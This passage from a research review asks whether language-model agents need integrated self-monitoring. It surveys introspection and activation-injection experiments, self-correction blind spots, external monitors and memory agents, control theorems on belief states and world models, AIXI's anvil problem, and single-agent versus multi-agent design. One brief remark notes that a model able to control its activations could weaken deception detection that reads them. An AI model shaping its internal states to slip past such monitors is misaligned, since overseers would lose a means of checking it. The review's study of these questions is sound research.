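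The larger network without monitoring had the highest score in the changing world, though its lead over the integrated agent was not significant either. Extra capacity may also explain why the integrated agent beat the add-on agent, whatever the added inputs contained, because integration doubled the number of inputs to the part that selects actions. Xie tested each connection separately and found that the self-model's forecast accounted for most of the gain (1.04 alone, against 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for surprise). But the forecast is also the connection that added the inputs, so this test can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the extra capacity. Xie suggests feeding in the same number of random signals as a control, but did not run it.

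The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit. Calculated from the means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between integrated monitoring and none is roughly −0.16 to +0.26, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a gain of a quarter. The agent is also tiny, with tens of thousands of parameters where a language model has billions, and it never has to keep to a plan. Xie also tried a two-dimensional world, but tested only the add-on modules there, and the agents barely learned to survive. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can be accurate without influencing the agent's decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether such influence improves results.

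### Can language models read their own internal states?

A monitor inside a language model can act only on what the model can detect about itself. Asking the model what it detects is unreliable because it can imitate the descriptions of thoughts in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed the model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. He recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that a concept such as bread produces in Anthropic's Claude models. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

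With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to catching errors. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally answered that the word was an accident, but it tended to answer that the word was intended when Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the activations before that word. The model was apparently comparing the text with an earlier internal state, and an agent could use a similar comparison to detect unintended actions. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly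 unreliable", and the setting is artificial.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar effect in Gemma 3 27B. Removing an internal pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Both models contained a signal that mostly did not appear in their answers, a little like the accurate modules that Xie's agent ignored.

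The signal may not contain much detail. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) presents evidence that models can tell that something unusual has happened without reliably telling what it was. With their most helpful prompt, however, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model's answers carried 1.05 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify which of nine concepts they had injected. A signal this vague could prompt an agent to stop and recheck its work, but the agent would have to find the faulty step some other way.

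In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, to test whether models can control their internal states. They showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to label new sentences or to write one that would get a given label. Models learned to do both for some patterns of activation, especially those with a clear meaning, such as moral versus immoral behaviour.

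Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that an outsider could do the same by reading the examples. If the sentences with one label all describe kind acts, a model can earn that label by describing another kind act, without access to its activations. They therefore made models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with a score computed from the models' activations as the only feedback. Across four models, any control was small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found small but significant control in three of ten models. Whether models can control their activations matters to people who want to detect deception by reading them, but it matters less here, because a self-monitoring agent needs to control its actions, which it can do without controlling its activations.

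In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models act on their own confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can judge its own knowledge should keep the questions it can answer. Ackerman checked how closely these choices matched the model's earlier results on the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models chose somewhat better than they could have from those signs alone, but across 17 models and four sets of questions the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is the maximum.

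Some of this weakness comes from how models use the signal. A few were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered every question correctly, perhaps because of habits from training. Newer models did better in Ackerman's tests, and the most capable models did best in Lindsey's. Most of the models in both sets of tests were from 2025 or earlier, so these abilities may well be stronger in current models.

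Some apparent self-knowledge is really general knowledge about AI. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. Frontier models' predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the frontier models' own. An agent can still use such knowledge, for example to double-check the kinds of work that AI assistants often get wrong. But a different model acting as an external monitor could supply that knowledge equally well.

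### Is a model a good judge of its own work?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues review later work, which found that whether self-correction works depends on the kind of error and how the model looks for it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a model might leave an error uncorrected. It may lack the knowledge to correct the error, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Many models corrected a user who said that one plus one is three but left the same error in their own text. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that they recovered from errors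 in their own answers only about a third as often as from the same errors in a user's message.

The models clearly had the knowledge to correct the error. Adding the word "Wait" after it shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one model on only 5,306 examples that contained corrections shrank it by 76%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which show polished answers and rarely include a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Training data for reasoning models includes many such corrections, and those models had little or no blind spot.

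Tsui planted these errors, however. When he presented errors that models had really made as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear. A model with a false belief about how a function works will probably approve code that relies on that belief, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which the strongest of three models, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8%. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper.

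Tests on code also suggest that a model judges its work better outside the conversation in which it did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix real software issues and then rate whether their fixes were correct. In a fresh context, models rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. The main change was that they rated broken fixes too highly. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias by itself, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

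This experiment comes closer than the others here to moving one monitor from inside an agent to outside it. The monitor does better outside, even though the weights and the task stay the same and only the position of the code changes. But the comparison may overstate the outside monitor's advantage, because each fix was a single action and the prompt already contained the relevant files. Three days into a project, a reviewer with a fresh context would not know which approaches had already failed unless someone had written them down.

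Reasoning models also check themselves while they work. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22–35% of their self-corrections came before any explicit sign of an error. Models without reasoning training rarely corrected themselves this early. This is a fairly strong form of integrated monitoring, because the doubt appears in the same text that determines what the model writes next. Many of the doubts were false alarms, but such corrections can catch errors that never produce an obvious contradiction.

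Such checks still miss most errors. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed only a very small share of the errors in reasoning models' solutions. Some reflections stopped early, and others changed the wording but kept the faulty logic.

A self-check can also introduce errors. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations based on a faulty simulation would still hold, then reviewed their own judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two. The formula for errors in long tasks counts only the errors that a check repairs, but a realistic version would also have to count the correct steps that the check spoils.

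### What happens when engineers add a monitor?

dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, added monitoring and memory separately to an existing agent, SwiftSage, in which a small, fast model proposes actions and a larger one makes plans. They tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks such as boiling water or growing a plant. Their self-reflection module has a rule-based gate that compares every proposed action with the list of valid ones, then repairs or blocks those that don't fit. Other rules look for signs that the agent is stuck. If it is, a separately prompted language model, the Critic, suggests a few corrective actions, which also have to pass through the gate.

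The module raised the average score from 51.67 to 64.33 out of 100 and the success rate from 24% to 41%. Scores rose on 24 of the 30 tasks. A memory of earlier episodes alone raised the average score to only 53.83, and the module and memory together raised it to 64.62.

Despite its name, the self-reflection module sits outside the models that choose the actions. But every action passes through it, so the agent cannot ignore it, whereas Xie's agent ignored its add-on modules. The module also adds new information, a correct list of the actions possible at that moment. The gate blocked about 20 actions per episode, while the Critic intervened effectively only 1.35 times. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from filtering out impossible actions, although dos Santos and Oliveira did not test the gate without the Critic.

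When they raised the Critic's limit from three calls per episode to six, the score fell to 52.95, almost back to where it started. They conclude that too much reflection is harmful. This test is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. On the shortest tasks, the Critic had averaged 0.67 effective calls per episode under the old limit, so few episodes can have reached three calls unless many calls had no effect. Yet the score on those tasks fell from 81.5 to 62.7. Random variation between runs may explain part of the drop, and the published scores have no error bars.

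*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a memory agent that has less power over the agent it watches. The memory agent is a second language model with its own context. At each step it reads the last eight messages, updates a bank of facts and failed attempts, and decides whether to add a short reminder to the acting agent's next prompt. The acting agent is otherwise unchanged and can ignore the reminder. In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the records showed an ordinary membership. The acting agent paid compensation because of this claim when it ran without the memory agent. A reminder from the memory agent to rely on verified records prevented the mistake.

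Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and measured success on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 for command-line work and τ²-Bench for customer service:

| Acting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, alone | With memory agent | τ²-Bench, alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 66.2% | 68.7% |

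Sonnet's gains come partly from the help of a stronger model. The Opus results are a better test of separate monitoring because the same model fills both roles, and these gains are small. The 2.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks out of 85, which could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues also varied what the memory agent did on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet as the acting model. Averaged across airline, retail and telecom tasks, with each category weighted equally, Sonnet scored 57.5% alone and 64.3% with the full memory agent. It scored 61.5% when it received the whole memory bank at every step, and 61.0% when the memory agent gave advice without keeping a bank. Selecting what to mention and keeping a record therefore both seem to help. It is less certain that withholding reminders at some steps helps. With a reminder at every step, Sonnet scored 63.5%, and it did slightly better than with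 the full memory agent when each individual task was weighted equally.

The quality of the monitor also matters. Wu and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory model for a larger acting model, which then solved 54 validation tasks, compared with 56 on its own. After training, the same memory model helped it solve 58. The differences are small, but they suggest that a poor monitor can be worse than none.

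Some outside monitors can also repair failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes lightweight automatic checks for problems such as loops and invented results. When a check flags a run, the software returns the agent to the last step at which it gathered facts and continues from there. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for a control that simply sampled again. It also raised overall success from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. The control is useful because any monitor that triggers a retry gets some of its benefit from the extra attempt.

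### Does the monitor have to be inside?

A monitor inside the agent should have access to information that never appears in the transcript. Software outside the agent can use such information too, by reading the model's activations, at least when the developer has access to the weights. Two papers describe monitors that judge an agent from outside using its internal states. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that these states revealed failed runs better than the length of the transcript or the similarity of its text to other runs. When failures were rare, many of the alarms were false, so the researchers recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs to review first. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the activations an agent has already computed, without any extra calls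 to the model. The classifier's usefulness depended heavily on the type of task.

Placement therefore matters mainly because it determines whether a monitor can affect what happens next. Xie's add-on modules did not, but the ScienceWorld gate did, even though it was outside the acting models. The information a monitor provides also matters. The gate had information about which actions were possible, and Wu's memory agent brought back facts that the acting agent had stopped using, so its reminders could help even though they were optional. Xie's modules only repeated information the network already had. An outside monitor can both affect what happens next and provide useful information, and the fresh-context results on code suggest that being separate from the work sometimes makes it more accurate.

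These experiments are weaker evidence on whether agents need integrated self-monitoring. Agents without the added monitors still finished some tasks, and Sonnet finished 37.6% of those on Terminal-Bench. But a capable language model may already check and correct itself as it writes, even without an added monitor. To test whether integrated self-monitoring is necessary, researchers would have to suppress a model's self-checking while leaving its other skills intact, and then see whether an external check, such as a proof checker or a reviewer with a fresh context, could restore its performance on long tasks.

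## What must any system remember and model to act well over many steps?

Theorems about control apply to every design that meets their assumptions, while experiments can test only designs that people have built. If integrated self-monitoring is logically necessary, a theorem could therefore show it. The best-known theorems show that a system needs memory and a model of the world, but they don't specify where it must keep them, and the self-knowledge they require is very limited.

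### What does an agent have to remember?

Most agents see only part of their situation. Control theorists describe this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this model, the world is in one of a set of states, and each action moves it to a new state with a fixed probability. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state but may not reveal it.

To act optimally, such an agent may need its whole history of actions and observations, which grows with every step. It can instead keep a compact summary called the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given that history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this idea to Åström in 1965. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that an agent that knows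 only its belief state can do as well as one that remembers the whole history.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b with this rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a moves the world from state s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observation o in the new state. The denominator, the overall chance of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

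Suppose a coding agent tries to repair a broken server. Its repairs work 80% of the time. A test passes 90% of the time on a working server and 20% of the time on a broken one. If the test passes, the agent should assign a probability of (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95%, to the server working. If the test fails, the probability is one in three.

The rule uses only the old belief, the action and the observation. The agent can therefore write "95%" in a file, discard the rest and end the session, and a new model call that reads the file can decide as well as the old one would have. This holds wherever the belief is stored, as long as the model can read it when deciding.

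Exact belief states are often too big to store. A project with 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states, and an exact belief state needs a probability for each. If the facts are independent, 30 probabilities are enough, and 30 separate files could hold them. But suppose two components use the same date format, and the agent doesn't know which of two formats it is. If one file gives each format a 50% chance for the first component and another file does the same for the second, treating those probabilities as independent wrongly gives a 50% chance of a mismatch. The agent also needs a record that the two components' formats are linked.

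These results show that a belief state is enough for optimal control, but they don't show that an agent needs one, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Nayebi proves that agents do need something similar. If two histories end with the same observation, an event might still have a 75% chance of following the first and a 25% chance of following the second. An agent whose memory is identical after both will bet correctly on the event only half the time on average, while one that can tell them apart will be right 75% of the time. An agent that does well on many such bets must therefore distinguish the histories in its memory. The theorem covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so an agent can safely forget anything that would never change a bet.

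*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a related theorem and illustrates it with a small simulated world. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach a target arm, either the upper or the lower. In one version of the world the controls work normally, and in the other, "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. The agent can't tell from the corridor which version it is in, so it has to try one arm, notice which way it went and turn back if necessary. Always guessing the same version would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because contradictory training experience left it unable to commit to an arm at the fork. Agents with a learned running memory succeeded 75–78% of the time, and one that saw its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time.

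Yamin and colleagues conclude that the agent must encode the version of the world internally, but their proof doesn't require this. "Memory" in the proof means any function of the history that the agent's decisions depend on, and the 88% agent received its recent history as extra input, much as a harness supplies a transcript. The theorem also compares moments when the agent sees exactly the same thing, so an agent that could leave a mark at the fork would see something different when it came back and might need no other memory.

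In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart that has to fetch a load from one end of a track and deliver it to the other, but can't see whether it is loaded. Its only memory is one external bit, which it can set or clear and which it sees with every observation. It sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, then drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. With enough bits, they argue, a decision-maker without internal memory can make the whole system act optimally. If the bits count as outside the decision-maker, this is a counterexample to the claim that acting well over time logically requires memory inside it.

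The environment can serve as memory when nobody intends it to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward with the shortest path drawn on the floor than an agent with 64 weights did without it. The agent did not make that path, so it is more like a hint from the researchers than a memory. In a better test, each agent left a fading trail as it moved, with no reward for doing so. The trail let a smaller agent match a larger one, though the evidence was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested.

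### Does good control require a model?

Remembering what has happened is different from knowing how the world works. People who argue that control requires such knowledge often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The paper concludes that a regulator which is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

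Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy. The theorem shows that the simplest regulators that achieve this respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. A heating controller that looks up a boiler setting for each outdoor temperature has a model in this sense, even though it can't predict the weather.

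The mapping can also be trivial, because the same response may be best in every state. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, as when a stock controller lets the shelves run empty every week. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original theorem assumes the regulator knows the exact state of the system. The theorem therefore leaves out agents that have to remember what they can no longer see.

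*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the argument by giving the regulator a limited memory and making it uncertain which task it will face. The regulator first receives data about the system and must compress it into memory. It then learns its task and must act using only that information and its memory. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the data reveals would change the best action in at least one of them. The memory must then contain everything the data reveals about the system. If it contains nothing more, it is equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's states, which is again a belief state.

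A coding agent that compacts its history is in a similar position. The argument only requires a bottleneck between the early data and the later decision, which can be a file of notes, although Wentworth describes the model as internal to the regulator.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator but has a weaker conclusion. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs that it updates. These beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's description of the system, so the result can't show that an agent contains any particular component.

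### The world model in a capable agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem. It assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions and never acts at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and n is called the goal depth. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ measures the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best.

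A world model here is an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine such an estimate for every transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at depth 1,000 (δ = 0.9) must encode the probability to within about 0.07.

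The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a machine starts on 30% of attempts. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals, either seeing the machine start at most k times in 100 attempts or seeing it start more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, switching near k = 30. An observer who finds the switching point can divide it by 100 to estimate the probability that the machine starts.

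An agent that only ever has to reach a state on the very next step doesn't need a world model. It can succeed by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely any action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive a useful estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Their theorem that agents achieving deep goals must contain a world model applies to the whole mapping from goals and histories to actions. So if a chain of model calls, together with its plan and files, achieves deep goals, the whole system contains a world model, even if each call handles only one step and no single call contains one.

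Their assumptions are strict, but the result seems fairly robust. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered world models, and their average error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half.

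The extension to partial observation is weaker than it looks. The goals in the proof concern the true states of the world, and after its first choice the agent can move at random until the right events occur, so it may achieve a goal without finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that could see nothing might be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

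Richens and colleagues also stress that an agent's policy can contain a world model that the agent doesn't use to plan. None of these theorems requires the agent to model its own plans, progress or confidence.

### What does it cost to separate the parts?

When several agents divide the work, the team may fail even if each agent has a perfectly accurate belief state. Suppose two agents each see only their own fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. To win, both must play the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

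Whatever one agent sees, the other's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each agent is right only half the time and the pair can't win more often than that. They can reach 50% by both always playing 0, which wins whenever the bits match. If each plays its own bit instead, they win only when both bits are 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

If each agent sends its bit to the other, they always win. A one-way message doesn't help, because the sender still has to guess. Better self-monitoring doesn't help either, because each agent already knows exactly how uncertain it is. The agents lack information about each other, and once they have exchanged it, each can keep its own copy, so they don't need shared memory.

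Planning over many steps is very hard for a team of agents that share an objective but see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2002) proves that finding the best joint plan for two or more such agents over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper has no such proof for a single agent.

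*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that the problem is difficult partly because separate agents generally lack a common equivalent of the belief state that summarises the past for a single agent. A plan has to specify what each agent will do after every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible actions and two possible observations, each agent has 128 possible plans for three steps and 2^1023 for ten.

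Free communication removes this extra difficulty. If the agents can send one another every observation immediately and without penalty, each can compute the same belief state. The team then faces a one-agent problem in which each action is a combination of all the agents' moves. That problem may still be hard to solve.

Dividing the work into independent parts also makes planning easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein considered teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If no agent's actions affect the others' states or observations, the problem becomes NP-complete, a much easier class. A common goal alone doesn't make the problem easier, but if these independent agents also have a single goal state as a team and every action carries the same penalty, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

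The complexity result concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary software projects are intractable for teams. But every message between language-model agents takes up space in a context window, so how much a real team loses will depend on how much its members have to tell one another.

### When does an agent need to know itself?

To decide whether to trust its own work, an agent needs a kind of self-knowledge: an estimate of its own reliability. If a failed action would cost $100 and a check that catches every error costs $2, the check is worthwhile only when the agent's error rate is above 2%. At a 5% error rate, skipping the check would cost $5 on average, so the agent should check, but at 1% the expected loss is only $1 and it should skip the check.

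Suppose an uncaught error loses an agent 100 units of value, and a check that catches every error uses 2. If half of the agent's actions have a 5% error rate and half have a 1% rate, it loses an average of 3 units per action if it never checks, 2 if it always checks and 1.5 if it checks only the riskier half. Knowing its own error rates therefore saves the agent 0.5 units per action compared with checking everything. If a check used only 0.1 units, the agent should check every action, and knowing its error rates would save nothing. If a 2-unit check caught only half of the errors, it would be worthwhile only for actions with error rates above 4%.

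A world model can include this kind of self-knowledge. In the server example, the 80% chance that a repair works is a transition probability in the update rule and also a fact about the agent's skill. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that is good at long sequences of repairs must encode such figures. This is a very limited self-model. A harness could calculate the agent's success rate for each type of action from a log and use those rates to decide which actions to check. An internal signal improves on the log only if it picks out the risky actions within a type. Many language models showed a signal of roughly this kind in Ackerman's Delegate Game, but it was weak.

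The agent AIXI is a test of whether self-knowledge is *logically* necessary. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) says that Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of these environments. Yet AIXI does not model itself as part of the world. It only receives observations from the environment and sends actions to it.

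AIXI seems to show that an agent can pursue distant rewards without a model of its own workings, as long as the environment can't interfere with the agent. But AIXI is a poor guide to what real agents need. No computer can run it, and it never makes mistakes in its calculations, so it has no reason to check them. It also bases every decision on a complete record of its past actions and observations, an extreme case of shared internal state, so it isn't evidence against the need for one central memory. The cart with the external bit is a better counterexample to that need.

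The usual reply is the anvil problem, in which AIXI's memory sits in a physical computer and one of its available actions drops an anvil on that computer. *The Problem with AIXI* explains that AIXI could predict what a camera pointed at the computer would show, but that none of its hypotheses connects the damage to its own future behaviour. It would expect to go on choosing actions as before. Punishing it afterwards could not teach it to avoid the action, because the agent would no longer exist.

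A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports that Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice, since an agent would form a self-model by watching itself act through its own camera. Others reply that any agent that learns by trial and error, including a person, can die from a mistake before learning to avoid it. This is true, but people who have seen an anvil crush something else can infer that it would crush them too. AIXI can't make this inference because it can't represent itself as an object that could be crushed.

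The anvil problem shows that an agent needs some self-knowledge or outside protection if its actions can destroy what it runs on. Neither has to amount to integrated self-monitoring. Suppose a coding agent could delete the folder that holds its session log. Either the agent must know that deleting the folder would end its work, or its harness must block the deletion. In both cases, the agent doesn't have to track its plans and confidence.

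### Can an external record be part of a mind?

The cart is a counterexample only if its bit is outside the system. Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a reason to doubt that it is. In *The extended mind*, they argue that things in the environment can be part of a person's mind if they play an active enough role in the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because his notebook plays the same role in his life as her memory does in hers. Gertler separates this claim about beliefs from the part of their argument about processing. A calculator that someone always carries and consistently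 uses may be part of that person's thinking. By the same reasoning, a test suite that an agent runs after every change might be part of its self-monitoring.

The argument fits some language-model agents better than it fits Otto. In YC-Bench, the harness inserted the agent's scratchpad into every prompt, so the agent didn't have to look anything up. A common objection to Clark and Chalmers is that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while written notes have meaning only because somebody reads them. This objection is weaker here because the agent's notes and the rest of its context window are both text that the model has to read. The scratchpad could be out of date, but human memories can be wrong too.

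A large code repository is a weaker case because each agent reads only a small part of it, and other agents can rewrite that part without telling anyone. For any one agent, it is more a shared reference than a personal memory.

If the extended mind argument is right, a text file that the harness adds to every prompt can give an agent shared internal state. If it is wrong, the file is outside the agent, and the cart with its bit is a counterexample to the claim that long tasks logically require shared internal state. Either way, these theorems allow the memory to be outside the model, as long as the model can read it when it has to decide.

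## Do agents with separate contexts fail where one agent succeeds?

When several agents divide a project, they can share information such as decisions through an external record, but only if one of them writes it down.

### Decisions that nobody writes down

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025) bases a well-known argument on this problem. Walden Yan wrote it as chief product officer of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He proposed two principles, which *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes. Agents should share "full agent traces, not just individual messages", and they should avoid conflicting decisions, because "actions carry implicit decisions".

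In Yan's example, as *Cognition / Devin* retells it, a lead agent has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The lead assigns the background to one helper and the bird to another. The first helper draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. The lead then has to combine two pieces that don't match.

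The helpers need more than the user's request, because by the time a lead agent delegates work on a real project, it has usually read files, run tools and settled questions that affect what each piece should be. Sending them its whole history would help more, but if they work at the same time, each still makes new choices that the other can't see. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) lists clashing styles, calls to different software interfaces and duplicate code as likely results. Yan instead proposed a single agent that takes every action in sequence with access to the full history.

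This argument concerns joint coherence, and it assumes that the unstated choices affect other agents' work and that different agents would make them differently. Neither assumption always holds. Copies of one model share habits, so they may well pick the same date format without discussing it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". But identical choices can also cause trouble, since separate branches need separate names.

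### More agents or more tokens?

In the same month as Yan's essay, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported success with the kind of system he warned against. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends out helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 to search for information. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

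The team also used far more computation. Constellation Research reports Anthropic's estimates that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more text.

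However, a single agent with four times the budget might not have matched the team, because everything it read would have had to pass through one context window. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of agent teams, quotes Anthropic's argument for separate windows. Each helper explores one part of the question and sends the lead a condensed version of its findings, so the lead's context doesn't have to hold all the pages they came from.

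The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Finding one company's directors doesn't depend on finding another's, and if two agents check the same company, they only waste some tokens. Anthropic itself warned that multiple agents were a poor fit for work that required them all to share the same context.

Anthropic's later advice was more cautious. The main message of its January 2026 guide, as summarized by gu-log (2026), was that most people don't need several agents. In the company's tests, teams of agents used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as comparable single agents, according to besthub.dev's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems*. Blockchain News quotes an experiment in which agents with separate software-development roles "spent more tokens on coordination than on actual work". The guide recommends dividing work by the context it requires. For example, an agent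 that writes a feature should also write the tests for it, because its context already includes what the feature is meant to do.

Cognition moved in the opposite direction, announcing in April 2026 that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale* explains that one agent still does the writing, while others review its work or advise it. The reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58% of them are severe. Devin can also hand pieces of a task to other Devins that work in parallel. Each of these gets a clean context, and the managing Devin can read their full histories. This gives the manager the full traces that Yan asked for, but the workers still can't see one another's choices as they make them.

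### The same budget for five designs

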